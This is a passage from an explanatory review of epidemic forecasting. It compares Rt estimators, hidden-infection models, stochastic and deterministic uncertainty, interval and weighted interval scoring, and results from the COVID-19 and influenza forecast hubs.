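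They estimated Rt each week of the 2023/24 season and compared each estimate with the curve the same method gave at the end of the season. ConvRt's 95% bands covered its later curve 96% of the time, and EpiNow2's covered its own later curve 76% of the time. On 31 December, ConvRt estimated Rt at 1.0 and EpiNow2 at 1.1, but the later estimate for that date was about 0.9. ConvRt took 3 seconds to fit a season's data, and EpiNow2 took 38 minutes.

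The 96% and 76% measure how well each method predicted its own revisions, not how accurate it was, because the true Rt is unknown. ConvRt also sets the width of its real-time bands using a stand-in for the true value, which may have helped it on this test. Simulated influenza seasons give better evidence because their true Rt is known. In two such seasons, both methods had similar average errors, between 0.02 and 0.04, but ConvRt's bands came closer to their stated coverage. They missed it by an average of 9 percentage points in one season and 3 in the other, compared with 17 and 5 for EpiNow2. Three methods that treat reported cases as new infections had average errors of 0.03 to 0.07.

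All the influenza tests used final counts, but forecasters have incomplete counts for the latest days. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that their method may perform worse with preliminary data, and that forecasters need to combine it with a nowcast of the counts.

### Models built around unreported infections

Some stochastic models put unreported infections in a separate group. Ouabo Kamkumo, Mbouandi Njiasse and Wunderlich (2025) start with a model that divides infected people into hidden and confirmed. Hidden infected people either recover unnoticed or test positive and join the confirmed group, where they isolate and infect nobody. Health authorities can count only the confirmed group, because they see people both enter and leave it. The numbers of susceptible, hidden infected and recovered people have to be estimated.

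Their COVID-19 model adds hospital care, deaths, vaccination and fading immunity. The authorities can observe recovery from a confirmed infection but not the later loss of immunity. The model therefore moves people who have recovered from a confirmed infection through three successive 30-day groups, during which they are fully immune. Their number remains known for these 90 days, after which they enter a hidden group. The researchers fitted the rates of transmission, testing and vaccination to German data from March 2020 to March 2023.

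In *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information* (2025), the same researchers applied an extended Kalman filter to this model. They simulated an epidemic that began with 300 undetected infections in a population of one million, and started the filter with an estimate of 750. The filter soon corrected the error and followed the hidden infections closely.

This tests the filter's calculations more than its ability to find unreported infections in a real epidemic, because the filter used the same equations and parameters as the simulation. Those parameters include the testing rate, which largely determines the estimated number of hidden infections. Suppose hidden infections would last 14 days on average without testing, and 1 in 56 hidden infected people tests positive each day. One infection in five is then eventually confirmed, and 100 new confirmed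 cases a day imply 5,600 hidden infected people. If the true testing rate were half as high, the same daily count would imply 11,200.

### What case counts cannot separate

A particle filter has the same difficulty if each simulation has its own reporting fraction. In the district example, 450 infections with 20% reporting and 1,800 infections with 5% reporting both give an expected count of 90. The two simulations therefore receive the same weight, and resampling doesn't favour either. A later slowdown in growth rarely shows which is right, because many unreported infections, a small population at risk or a lower β could explain it equally well.

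King and colleagues had this problem when they first fitted a deterministic model to the Ebola data. The likelihood was almost the same for every reporting fraction, because a change in the starting conditions could offset a change in the fraction. They therefore fixed the fraction at 20%, which did not affect the quality of the fit.

A filter can still forecast reported cases well when the number of unreported infections is uncertain. *Adaptive Bayesian Learning and Forecasting of Epidemic Evolution* (Gaglione, Braca and colleagues, 2020) tracked COVID-19 in Lombardy and the United States with an SIR model whose infection and recovery rates could change from day to day. After lockdown, its forecasts had an average error below 5% at seven days and below 10% at 14 days. The model was forecasting officially published numbers, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how many infections went unreported.

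Estimating hidden infections requires data beyond reported cases. Goldwasser and colleagues note that if the reporting fraction, the share of infections that are reported, changes over time, ConvRt needs a separate estimate of it, for example from antibody surveys. CovidEstim, another program they compare, combines cases and deaths with such surveys to estimate how the reporting fraction changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

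### Testing a random sample

Another solution is to test people at random, whether or not they feel ill. The UK's Office for National Statistics did this in its COVID-19 Infection Survey. If 50 people in a random sample of 5,000 are infected, the estimate for a city of one million is 10,000 current infections, with a 95% interval of roughly 7,200 to 12,800 if the test makes no errors. This estimate does not depend on who seeks a test, and comparing it with reported cases gives the reporting fraction.

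Richter, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Local dynamical survival analysis and human sensor networks for epidemic tracking*, propose following a random sample of people over time, which they call a human sensor network, and recording when each person is infected, becomes infectious and recovers. In an SEIR model, the share of the population still susceptible on a given day is also the probability that a randomly chosen person has not yet caught the disease. Researchers can therefore use the participants' dates to estimate the model's rates and the size of each group without assuming anything about the reporting fraction.

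Richter and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated SEIR epidemic with 5,000 people and an R0 of 2.5. They fitted the model to five days of data at a time and repeated the test 500 times for each of four starting dates. The 95% intervals contained the true future susceptible share 93 to 96% of the time and the true future infectious share 96 to 98% of the time. In one example, data from days 10 to 15 were enough to forecast the rest of the epidemic accurately.

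These results come from ideal conditions. The simulated epidemic followed the same equations as the fitted model, its rates never changed, and 5% of the population had already caught the disease at the start. The researchers also knew the exact date of every event. In a real study, participants would take tests every few days at most, and it would be hard to tell from a test when someone moved from the exposed to the infectious stage.

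A more realistic test used an agent-based model that simulates the daily contacts of about 11 million individual people in Ohio. The estimated rates were much less stable, so Richter and colleagues forecast only one week at a time. Even then, forecasts of the exposed and infectious groups drifted from the simulated values during some weeks. The researchers also checked whether the rates had changed from one week to the next. A clear change was a warning that forecasts for the next one or two weeks would be poor, but stable rates did not guarantee good forecasts.

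A random sample is least useful at the start of an outbreak. If one person in 10,000 is infected, a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no infected people. Richter and colleagues therefore expect methods based on case counts to remain important while infections are rare.

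## Do stochastic models state their uncertainty more accurately than deterministic ones?

A stochastic model takes more computing time than a deterministic one, and modellers justify the extra time mainly by the uncertainty intervals it produces. Researchers can check how often those intervals contain the true R0 in simulated epidemics, where they know its value, or compare real forecasts with the cases that follow.

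### Running totals and false precision

In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King and colleagues simulated Ebola-like epidemics with a stochastic SEIR model. R0 was 1.4, the population was the size of Guinea's, and surveillance reported a fifth of infections. They generated 500 epidemics of 39 weeks at each of three values (0, 0.2 and 0.5) of ψ, the extra variation in reported counts. They then fitted a deterministic version of the same model to each epidemic twice, once to the weekly counts and once to running totals. They estimated R0, the reporting fraction and ψ, and fixed the other parameters at their true values.

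The fits to weekly counts and to running totals both gave roughly the right R0 on average, because the two grow at the same exponential rate. But with running totals, the 99% intervals for R0 were far narrower and contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The analyst would have had little warning of this, since the fitted curve lay close to the data and the estimate of ψ was much too low.

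The intervals fail because errors in a running total carry over. If a district misses 50 cases in week 10, every later total is 50 too low, but the fitting method treats the errors in these totals as independent. When weekly errors are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals for weeks 30 and 31 have a correlation of 0.98, so the second total adds much less information than an independent measurement would.

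Both fits used the deterministic model, so this experiment measures the harm done by running totals. It can't show whether a stochastic model would have had better coverage, because King and colleagues did not fit one to the simulated epidemics.

### The 2014 Ebola data

The study's main comparison used West African case counts up to 1 October 2014, with a stochastic SEIR model fitted to weekly counts and a deterministic one fitted to running totals. For Sierra Leone, the stochastic forecast had a much wider 95% band, which grew with the forecast horizon. The two forecasts differed in both model and data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference widened the band.

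The paper's appendix gives estimates for all four combinations, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Data | R0, Liberia | R0, Sierra Leone | ψ, Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Weekly counts | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 0.24 |
| Deterministic | Weekly counts | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) | 0.23 |
| Stochastic | Running totals | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 1.3 (1.2–1.3) | 0.02 |
| Deterministic | Running totals | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) | 0.02 |

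Switching from weekly counts to running totals cut the width of Liberia's interval from 0.5 to 0.2, but changing the model made no visible difference. One likely reason is that Liberia was reporting 200 to 400 cases a week by September, enough that random variation in individual infections was small compared with reporting noise of about 50%.

The stochastic fit also helped King and colleagues find that their model was wrong. They ran 500 simulations of each fitted model and measured the correlation between each week's cases and the previous week's. For Guinea, Liberia and the three countries combined, the correlation in the real data was higher than in nearly all the simulations, so real counts changed more smoothly. Sierra Leone's data passed this check but looked less plausible on stricter ones. King and colleagues suspect that geography explains the mismatch, because cases flared up in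 shifting local hotspots, while in the model everyone mixed with everyone. An analyst could run the same check on a deterministic model by simulating its reporting noise, so the benefit comes as much from comparing simulations with data as from the choice of model.

The paper ends with four principles:

1. Fit models to raw counts, never to running totals.
2. If a fit has to violate an assumption, such as independent errors, check how much that affects the results.
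3. Avoid forecasts from deterministic models, which cannot convey uncertainty accurately.
4. Prefer stochastic models in most circumstances, and compare their simulations with the data to tell a wrong model from real randomness.

The simulations directly support the first principle. Testing the third and fourth requires studies that keep the data the same and change only the stochastic part of the model.

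### Changing only the stochastic part

In *A Linear Noise Approximation for Stochastic Epidemic Models*, Fintzi, Wakefield and Minin (2020) simulated 1,000 outbreaks for each of three diseases resembling Ebola, influenza and COVID-19. They fitted deterministic and stochastic SEIR models to the same weekly counts, with the same kind of reporting noise. For all three diseases, the deterministic model's 80% intervals were narrower and contained the true R0 and reporting fraction less than 80% of the time. The stochastic model, which treats random departures from the epidemic's average course as normally distributed, produced intervals that contained the true values about 80% of the time or slightly more. For the Ebola-like outbreaks, the deterministic model typically took about 4 minutes to fit and the stochastic one 3.8 hours. A method that simulated the epidemic in hourly steps took 210 hours.

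This is good evidence that leaving out chance can make intervals too narrow even when the analyst uses the right data. But the simulated populations were small enough for chance to matter, from about 2,000 people for Ebola to tens of thousands for influenza.

Leaving out chance can also shift parameter estimates. In *Accelerating Bayesian inference for stochastic epidemic models using incidence data* (2023), a deterministic fit underestimated the reporting fraction and usually overestimated R0. The model assumed that each infection had the same independent chance of being reported, so a lower reporting fraction meant more noise around the same expected count. If 200 reported cases are expected, the standard deviation is 10 when half of infections are reported and 14 when 5% are. The estimated reporting fraction was too low because the deterministic model needed this extra noise to explain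 the differences between its curve and the data.

*Noise Is Not Error* compares a deterministic and a stochastic model of Ebola's spread in different counties. The models are identical except that the stochastic one includes chance in transmission. They gave similar average growth rates, 0.62 in the deterministic model and 0.59 in the stochastic one. The estimated standard deviation of growth rates between counties was 0.16 (interval 0.11 to 0.25) in the deterministic model but only 0.03 (interval 0 to 0.15) in the stochastic one. Health officials relying on the deterministic model might have looked for local causes of differences that were mostly due to chance.

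Deterministic models can also give wider intervals than stochastic ones. When Fintzi and colleagues fitted their models to the real West African data, the deterministic model's intervals for case counts were wider. Its single smooth curve missed many observations, so the fit needed more reporting noise to account for them, while the stochastic model could follow local rises and falls. Both sets of intervals were for weeks already used to fit the models, so this comparison does not show which model would have forecast better.

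In *Model selection and parameter estimation for dynamic epidemic models via iterated filtering*, Stocks, Britton and Höhle (2018) separated the types of noise further. They used weekly rotavirus cases in Germany from 2001 to 2008 and kept the transmission equations the same throughout.

| Randomness in transmission | Reporting noise | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% interval for R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
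| None | Poisson | 8.8% | 1.065–1.066 |
| None | Negative binomial | 96.2% | 1.021–1.083 |
| Chance in individual infections | Negative binomial | 90.6% | 0.981–1.031 |
| Chance and rate noise | Negative binomial | 96.5% | 0.986–1.027 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from the extra reporting noise in the negative binomial version. Adding chance in individual infections did not improve coverage, as expected in a country of 82 million people. The 8.8% somewhat overstates the first model's failure, because Stocks and colleagues multiplied the reported cases by up to 23 to correct for under-reporting. Multiplying a Poisson count by 23 makes its standard deviation almost five times that of a Poisson distribution with the new mean.

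The second and fourth models had almost the same coverage, but the fourth fitted much better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. With rate noise in the fourth model, randomness in transmission alone produced intervals that contained 93.7% of the data, compared with 28.9% for the third model.

In the deterministic model with negative binomial noise, the spread is about 47% of the expected count whether the forecast is for next week or next year, because reporting errors do not accumulate. Since errors from rate noise do, a deterministic model can have the right coverage on past data and still give intervals that are too wide next week and too narrow in three months. Stocks and colleagues did not test this, because they calculated intervals only for weeks used in the fit.

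Chance becomes important again when a disease is near elimination. *Comparison of stochastic and deterministic models for gambiense sleeping sickness* found that the two models gave very similar median results for a health zone in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The stochastic model gave more uncertainty about new infections and a longer period in which it was unclear whether transmission had ended.

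### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Nishiura (2011), in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, tested a stochastic model on the 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan. The model draws each week's cases from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the previous week's count multiplied by a growth factor, which falls as fewer people remain susceptible. It has two unknowns, the initial reproduction number and the number of people susceptible at the start. Nishiura made forecasts from weeks 15, 18, 21 (when cases peaked) and 24 of the data.

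The forecast from week 15 put the initially susceptible population at 11.3 billion, although Japan has about 120 million people, and predicted a peak of 230 to 283 million cases in a single week. Its estimate of the reproduction number, 1.14, was almost the same as the 1.13 later estimated from the full epidemic. Early growth was enough to estimate the reproduction number but not the population at risk, as in the logistic forecasts of COVID-19. Limiting the susceptible population to the population of Japan cut the average error by more than 99%.

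The forecast made at week 18 captured the shape of the epidemic but underestimated weekly cases. For the forecasts made at weeks 21 and 24, every later count fell inside the 95% intervals, but by then the hardest part to forecast had passed. The intervals were also wider than true 95% intervals, because Nishiura tried 1,000 combinations of parameters and used the lowest and highest limits from all of them.

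In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), Funk, Camacho and colleagues evaluated their weekly Ebola forecasts for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes Freetown. They had fitted a stochastic SEIR model whose transmission rate followed a random walk. For the evaluation, they kept these fits and changed only how the forecast continued after the last data point.

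To measure calibration, Funk and colleagues noted where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. They ran a statistical test on each version and took a p-value of 0.1 or more to mean no evidence of poor calibration, and 0.01 or less to mean good evidence of it.

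| Chance in infections and reporting after the last data point | Transmission rate | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| No | Random walk | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| Yes | Fixed | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Yes | Random walk | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The versions without further chance events were better calibrated. The version the team published during the epidemic, which included chance events and a fixed transmission rate, was poorly calibrated at every horizon. Funk and colleagues point out that they would have noticed this at the time if they had tracked calibration. The p-values do not show whether that version's intervals were too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place.

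This result suggests that more randomness doesn't always improve a forecast, but it does not favour deterministic models in general, because even the versions labelled deterministic started from thousands of epidemics taken from the stochastic fit, with different infection numbers and transmission rates. Funk and colleagues also tested an SEIR model that was deterministic throughout, with a constant transmission rate, and two simpler statistical models. The table compares these three models with the version in the first row above. The spread is roughly a standard deviation, measured in weekly cases, and the ranked probability score is better when it is lower.

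| Model | Spread at 1, 2 and 3 weeks | Ranked probability score at 1, 2 and 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| SEIR with stochastic fit | 91, 150, 230 | 31, 50, 81 |
| Autoregressive (next week's cases depend on this week's) | 61, 77, 90 | 31, 43, 53 |
| No expected change in cases | 41, 42, 44 | 35, 48, 60 |
| Deterministic SEIR | 340, 400, 490 | 97, 120, 160 |

The deterministic model had the widest forecasts and the worst scores. It could not reproduce the downturn in cases because its transmission rate was constant, so the comparison tests the effect of a constant rate as well as the effect of leaving out chance.

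The SEIR model with the stochastic fit was the best calibrated up to three weeks ahead, but the autoregressive model scored better from two weeks onward. The SEIR forecasts tended to be too high. On average, about 60% of the forecast probability lay above the eventual count at two weeks, and about 72% at five weeks. Transmission fell throughout the epidemic, but the model projected no trend. The random walk on the logarithm of the transmission rate also made very high values possible. With at most 24 forecasts at each horizon, the calibration test could detect only fairly serious problems, so a high p-value does not prove good calibration.

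New Zealand's forecasts for the winter of 2025 erred in a different direction. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) used a renewal equation with a randomly varying Rt, fitted with a particle filter. They evaluated 28-day forecasts from 20 weekly start dates between May and September.

| Forecast target | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
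|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60.9% | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 62.7% | 99.6% |
| RSV hospital admissions | 68.5% | 98.2% |

RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) mainly affects infants and older people. Every figure is above its target, and Plank and colleagues describe the model as overly conservative. If forecast errors were normally distributed, the COVID-19 case intervals would be 27% too wide at the 50% level and 43% too wide at the 95% level. This may be because the researchers set the amount of noise by hand, choosing values that gave a good visual fit.

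Small counts explain part of the excess coverage for RSV. If one admission a day is expected, even a perfect 95% interval runs from 0 to 3 and contains 98% of outcomes, because admissions come in whole numbers. High average coverage also hid some systematic errors. The first COVID-19 forecasts, for example, picked up the winter rise late and were too low, but most of the later counts still fell inside the wide intervals.

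### Are wide intervals safe or useless?

Some forecasts have high coverage because their intervals are too wide. In *Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations*, the 90% intervals for cases one week ahead in regions of Wisconsin in autumn 2020 contained 98.6% of outcomes and were much wider than necessary.

The interval score weighs width against missed outcomes. For a 95% interval it is

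width + 40 × the distance by which the outcome misses the interval

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. The factor of 40 is 2/0.05, which makes the correct 95% interval the one with the lowest average score. Suppose the number of patients in a hospital next week is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20:

| Interval | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
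| 80 to 120 (half the correct width) | 67% | 178 |
| 61 to 139 (correct) | 95% | 94 |
| 22 to 178 (twice the correct width) | 99.99% | 157 |

Doubling the interval's width does nearly as much harm as halving it. If the hospital prepares beds up to the top of the interval, it runs short about one week in six with the narrow forecast and about one week in 40 with the correct one. With the wide forecast, it prepares 39 more beds than with the correct one, to avoid a shortage that would otherwise happen one week in 40. Those beds may be worth having if a shortage would cause deaths, but the hospital can judge that only if the forecast gives the right probability of needing them. Moore and colleagues' preference for intervals that are too wide still makes sense when a forecaster must err in one direction.

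Funk and colleagues recommend first discarding poorly calibrated models, then choosing among the rest for narrow intervals or good scores. For two-week Ebola forecasts, a forecaster following this rule would choose the SEIR model with the stochastic fit, while one using only the ranked probability score would choose the autoregressive model. A health ministry that needs the probability of running out of beds has reason to follow the rule, but the autoregressive forecast would be better for a ministry that wants the smallest typical error.

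## Which kinds of model forecast best when many are compared on the same outbreaks?

The result of a test of one or two models depends heavily on how they were built. In Funk and colleagues' Ebola comparison, for example, the deterministic model had a constant transmission rate, which alone was enough to make it miss the downturn. Forecast hubs offer a broader test, because dozens of teams forecast the same outbreak on the same dates and the organisers score all the forecasts the same way.

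### Forecast hubs and the baseline

A forecast hub collects forecasts from independent teams in a common format. In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues trace the idea to climate modelling. Researchers later adapted it to dengue and influenza. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub opened in April 2020 as a partnership between the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

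Teams submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, so they cannot adjust a model with hindsight. A full submission to the COVID-19 hubs has 23 quantiles for each place and week. Each quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. The middle quantile is the median forecast, and the other 22 are the ends of 11 prediction intervals.

The hub also makes a deliberately naive forecast, called the baseline. Its median for every future week is the latest weekly count, and its intervals reflect how much the count has changed from week to week in the past. A model that cannot beat the baseline is no more useful to a health service than assuming the count will stay the same.

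### The weighted interval score

Hubs rank models mainly by the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the interval scores of all the intervals with the error of the median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it as

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αk/2) × ISk] / (K + ½)

Here y is the outcome, m is the median forecast and K is the number of intervals. Interval k should miss the outcome with probability αk, so αk is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score, ISk, is its width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 2/αk times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. Lower scores are better.

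Suppose a forecast of weekly deaths has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 41 to 159, and 150 people die. The median is off by 50, and half of that is 25. The 50% interval is 40 wide and misses by 30, so its interval score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.25 to give 40. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so its score is just its width of 118, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.025 to give about 3. The total is 68, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 27.2.

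The table compares this forecast with two more confident ones that have the same median.

| Forecast | WIS if 100 people die | WIS if 150 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 50% interval 80 to 120, 95% interval 41 to 159 | 5.2 | 27.2 |
| 50% interval 93 to 107, 95% interval 80 to 120 | 1.8 | 41.0 |
| The single number 100 | 0 | 50 |

For a single number, the WIS is simply the size of the error. With many intervals, it comes close to the ranked probability score.

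Because the WIS is in the same units as the data, the largest outbreaks dominate an average across places. Some evaluations therefore take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, so that a forecast of twice the true number receives the same penalty in a small state as in a large one. Most evaluations report a relative WIS, in which the baseline scores 1 and a model with half the baseline's WIS scores 0.5.

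### Deaths in the US hub

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the baseline with 27 other models on forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and October 2021. The 27 included the hub's ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible models. Eighteen of the 27 beat the baseline, and the ensemble had the best average score.

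The table shows the ensemble, the baseline and five other models. The descriptions of the random walk and the renewal model come from *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020).

| Model | Method | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combination of all eligible models | 0.61 | 90% |
| MechBayes | SEIR-type model with a drifting transmission rate | 0.63 | 93% |
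| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep learning | 0.75 | 84% |
| CEID-Walk | Random walk with a trend | 1.00 | 78% |
| Baseline | Latest count carried forward | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Variant of the SEIR model | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | Renewal equation with a forecast of Rt | 3.17 | 87% |

Models built on transmission equations rank near both the top and the bottom of the table. Cramer and colleagues also found both mechanistic and mostly statistical models among the best performers. Three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, so a model could do well without other data.

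The renewal model's 95% intervals contained 87% of outcomes, close to the baseline's 88%, yet its average score was more than three times as high (worse). Coverage does not measure how wide the intervals are or how far the misses fall outside them. One likely cause of the poor score is that errors in Rt compound. With a generation time of five days, a model that uses an Rt of 1.5 when the true value is 1.2 overestimates infections by a factor of 3.5 after four weeks. A few such forecasts in large states can account for most of the average score.

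*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* tested a renewal model that kept Rt constant after the forecast date and so continued the latest exponential trend. Its forecasts of cases two weeks ahead scored 40% worse than those of an ensemble of other teams' models. The average of forecasts drawn by hand by a few volunteers scored 11% better than that ensemble. When German cases peaked in November 2020, the volunteers adapted fastest, possibly because they knew about the new restrictions.

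### How MechBayes worked

MechBayes is the hub's best evidence for letting the transmission rate change at random. Gibson, Reich and Sheldon (2020), in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, describe it as an SEIR model with two added groups, for people who will die and people who have died. The equations are deterministic within each day, but the logarithm of the transmission rate, β, takes a random step with standard deviation 0.2 from one day to the next. The reporting fraction also follows a random walk, so the model can attribute a rise in cases to more testing instead of more transmission. The fit uses reported cases and deaths, with negative binomial noise in each.

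The random walk in the transmission rate β stops at the last data point, and MechBayes forecasts with β held constant at its average over the last ten days. The forecast intervals therefore include uncertainty about past transmission and the other parameters, plus reporting noise. They leave out future changes in transmission and randomness in individual infections. Continuing the walk would have made the intervals too wide to be much use. With daily steps of 0.2, the logarithm of β would have a standard deviation of 1.06 after four weeks, so a change of one standard deviation would multiply or divide the transmission rate by 2.9.

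Between May and October 2020, MechBayes's median forecasts were off by an average of 33 deaths per state per week, compared with 47 for the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained 94.8% of outcomes. It beat the baseline in 21 of 23 weeks, with the largest margin in July, when deaths were rising quickly.

Holding β constant did little harm partly because deaths lag infections by about three weeks. Case forecasts don't benefit from such a delay. In the European hub's first year, the ensemble's performance was stable from one to four weeks ahead for deaths but declined for cases. The success of MechBayes is therefore stronger evidence for tracking past changes in transmission than for simulating future ones.

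Some of the model's accuracy was also due to the people who ran it. On 25 June 2020, New Jersey reported nearly 1,600 deaths in one day because it had begun to include probable COVID-19 deaths. A model with a flexible β would fit such a jump as a surge in transmission. Gibson and colleagues inspected plots of every forecast, looked for documented reporting problems and used their judgement to spread the excess deaths over earlier days. A hub scores the whole procedure, including these corrections, so its scores do not show how much of a model's accuracy comes from its equations and how much from careful handling of the data.

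Two other models with time-varying rates give similar evidence. *A semi-parametric, state-space compartmental model with time-dependent parameters* (O'Dea and Drake, 2022) fitted its model to California each week, using only the data available at the time. The model consistently beat a naive baseline and often scored close to or better than a strong ensemble. The model in *Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission using tests, cases, deaths, and seroprevalence data* (2020) gave precise and well-calibrated forecasts one week ahead, but forecast poorly four weeks ahead when its rates were changing quickly, as in the winter wave.

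### Comparing types of model

A ranking by average score can mislead because teams do not all forecast the same things. If most statistical models covered calm months and most mechanistic models covered the winter waves, the statistical models would look better even if the two types were equally good.

Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, tried to remove such differences. They used 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths from 47 models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, made between March 2021 and March 2023. They classified each model as agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical or other, and scored the forecasts on a log scale. They then fitted a regression that adjusted for country, date, the state of the epidemic, forecast horizon and differences between individual models.

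Some types of model seemed to forecast better than others before the adjustment, but there was little systematic difference after it. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, though the evidence for this was weak.

This result is less precise than the number of forecasts suggests. The sample for comparing types of model is 47 models in five groups, because hundreds of forecasts from the same model are mostly evidence about that model. The study also left much of the variation in performance unexplained. It gives good reason to doubt that any type had a large general advantage, but it could have missed a modest one.

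Simulated epidemics avoid the problem of unequal difficulty because every model can forecast every outbreak. They can also be more varied than US states, which all went through the same pandemic. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee used an agent-based simulator of COVID-19 in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025). They set each of four disease parameters to its usual value, half that value or double it, and combined these settings with four patterns of mobility to produce 3⁴ × 4 = 324 epidemics of 300 days each. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead.

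The table shows average ranks by WIS, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The two group rows are averages of the published ranks.

| Model or group | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Best SIR-type model (SIRH3) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SEIR model with mobility data | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| All four autoregressive models | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| All seven mechanistic models | 0.48 | 0.45 |
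| Moving average (baseline) | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Of the autoregressive models, ARIMA uses only past hospital numbers, while vector autoregression also uses infections and mobility. At the longer horizon, all four autoregressive models fell in rank and all seven mechanistic models rose, which removed nearly all of the difference between the groups. However, ranks are relative, so some models must rise when others fall. Even the moving average, which does not model transmission, rose. The result suggests that extrapolating recent values works less well as the horizon grows, but it does not show that mechanistic models become accurate.

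The best model also depended on the state of the epidemic. Vector autoregression had an average rank of 2.6 out of 14 when Rt was between 1.2 and 3, but 6.3 when it was between 0.5 and 0.8. The SEIR model with mobility data was the best when Rt was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when Rt was between 1.2 and 3. Vector autoregression also had the advantage of daily data on infections and mobility, which real forecasters seldom have. Its scores worsened as those data became less frequent, while the SEIR model needed only occasional mobility data. Béchade and colleagues therefore recommend the SEIR model when such data arrive weekly or less often.

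### Mechanistic does not mean stochastic

None of these comparisons directly tests whether randomness improves a forecast. Some mechanistic models are deterministic, such as an SEIR curve fitted to case counts, and some stochastic models, such as ARIMA, contain no transmission equations. MechBayes uses deterministic daily equations and lets its rates change randomly only while it is being fitted to past data.

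The labels that hubs use can hide the difference. For its influenza evaluation, the CDC sorted models by keywords in the teams' descriptions. It classed models described with "SEIR" as mechanistic, those with "random walk" as statistical, and those with "Bayesian" as artificial intelligence and machine learning. A Bayesian SEIR model whose transmission rate follows a random walk would match keywords for all three categories.

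Nearly every hub forecast is also probabilistic, because the format requires quantiles. A team with a deterministic model can produce them by varying the parameters or adding a spread based on the size of past errors. To isolate the effect of chance in transmission, a hub would need pairs of submissions that differ only in whether they include it, as in the single-model experiments. Cramer and colleagues note that the US hub did not collect experiments in which teams switched individual model features on and off.

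### Influenza since 2021

The CDC has run FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge, since 2013, and teams have forecast weekly hospital admissions since the 2021–22 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers the first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts, and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* covers the third.

| Season | Models that beat the baseline | Rank of the ensemble |
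|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 5th |
| 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 2nd |

The only model to beat the ensemble in 2023–24 contained no transmission equations. It combined machine-learning models based on decision trees with an autoregressive model. *Flusion* (2024) explains that hospitals had been reporting influenza admissions in this system only since the COVID-19 pandemic, too short a time to show much of the seasonal pattern, so the model also learned from older kinds of influenza data. Learning from older data works for influenza, which returns every winter, but a new disease has no earlier seasons to learn from.

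Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the best model in 2024–25 had an average WIS of 128.6, about 9% better than the ensemble's 140.8. Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. However, the best model in one season is not a safe choice for the next. Nagraj, Williams and Turner (2023) found that FluSight teams performed inconsistently across locations and that their relative performance could change between seasons.

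The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) runs RespiCast, a forecasting hub for respiratory diseases. The models listed there include a stochastic, age-structured compartmental model of COVID-19. Another model searches past data for the weeks most similar to the latest ones and forecasts from what happened next, without modeling how disease spreads.

### Failures near turning points

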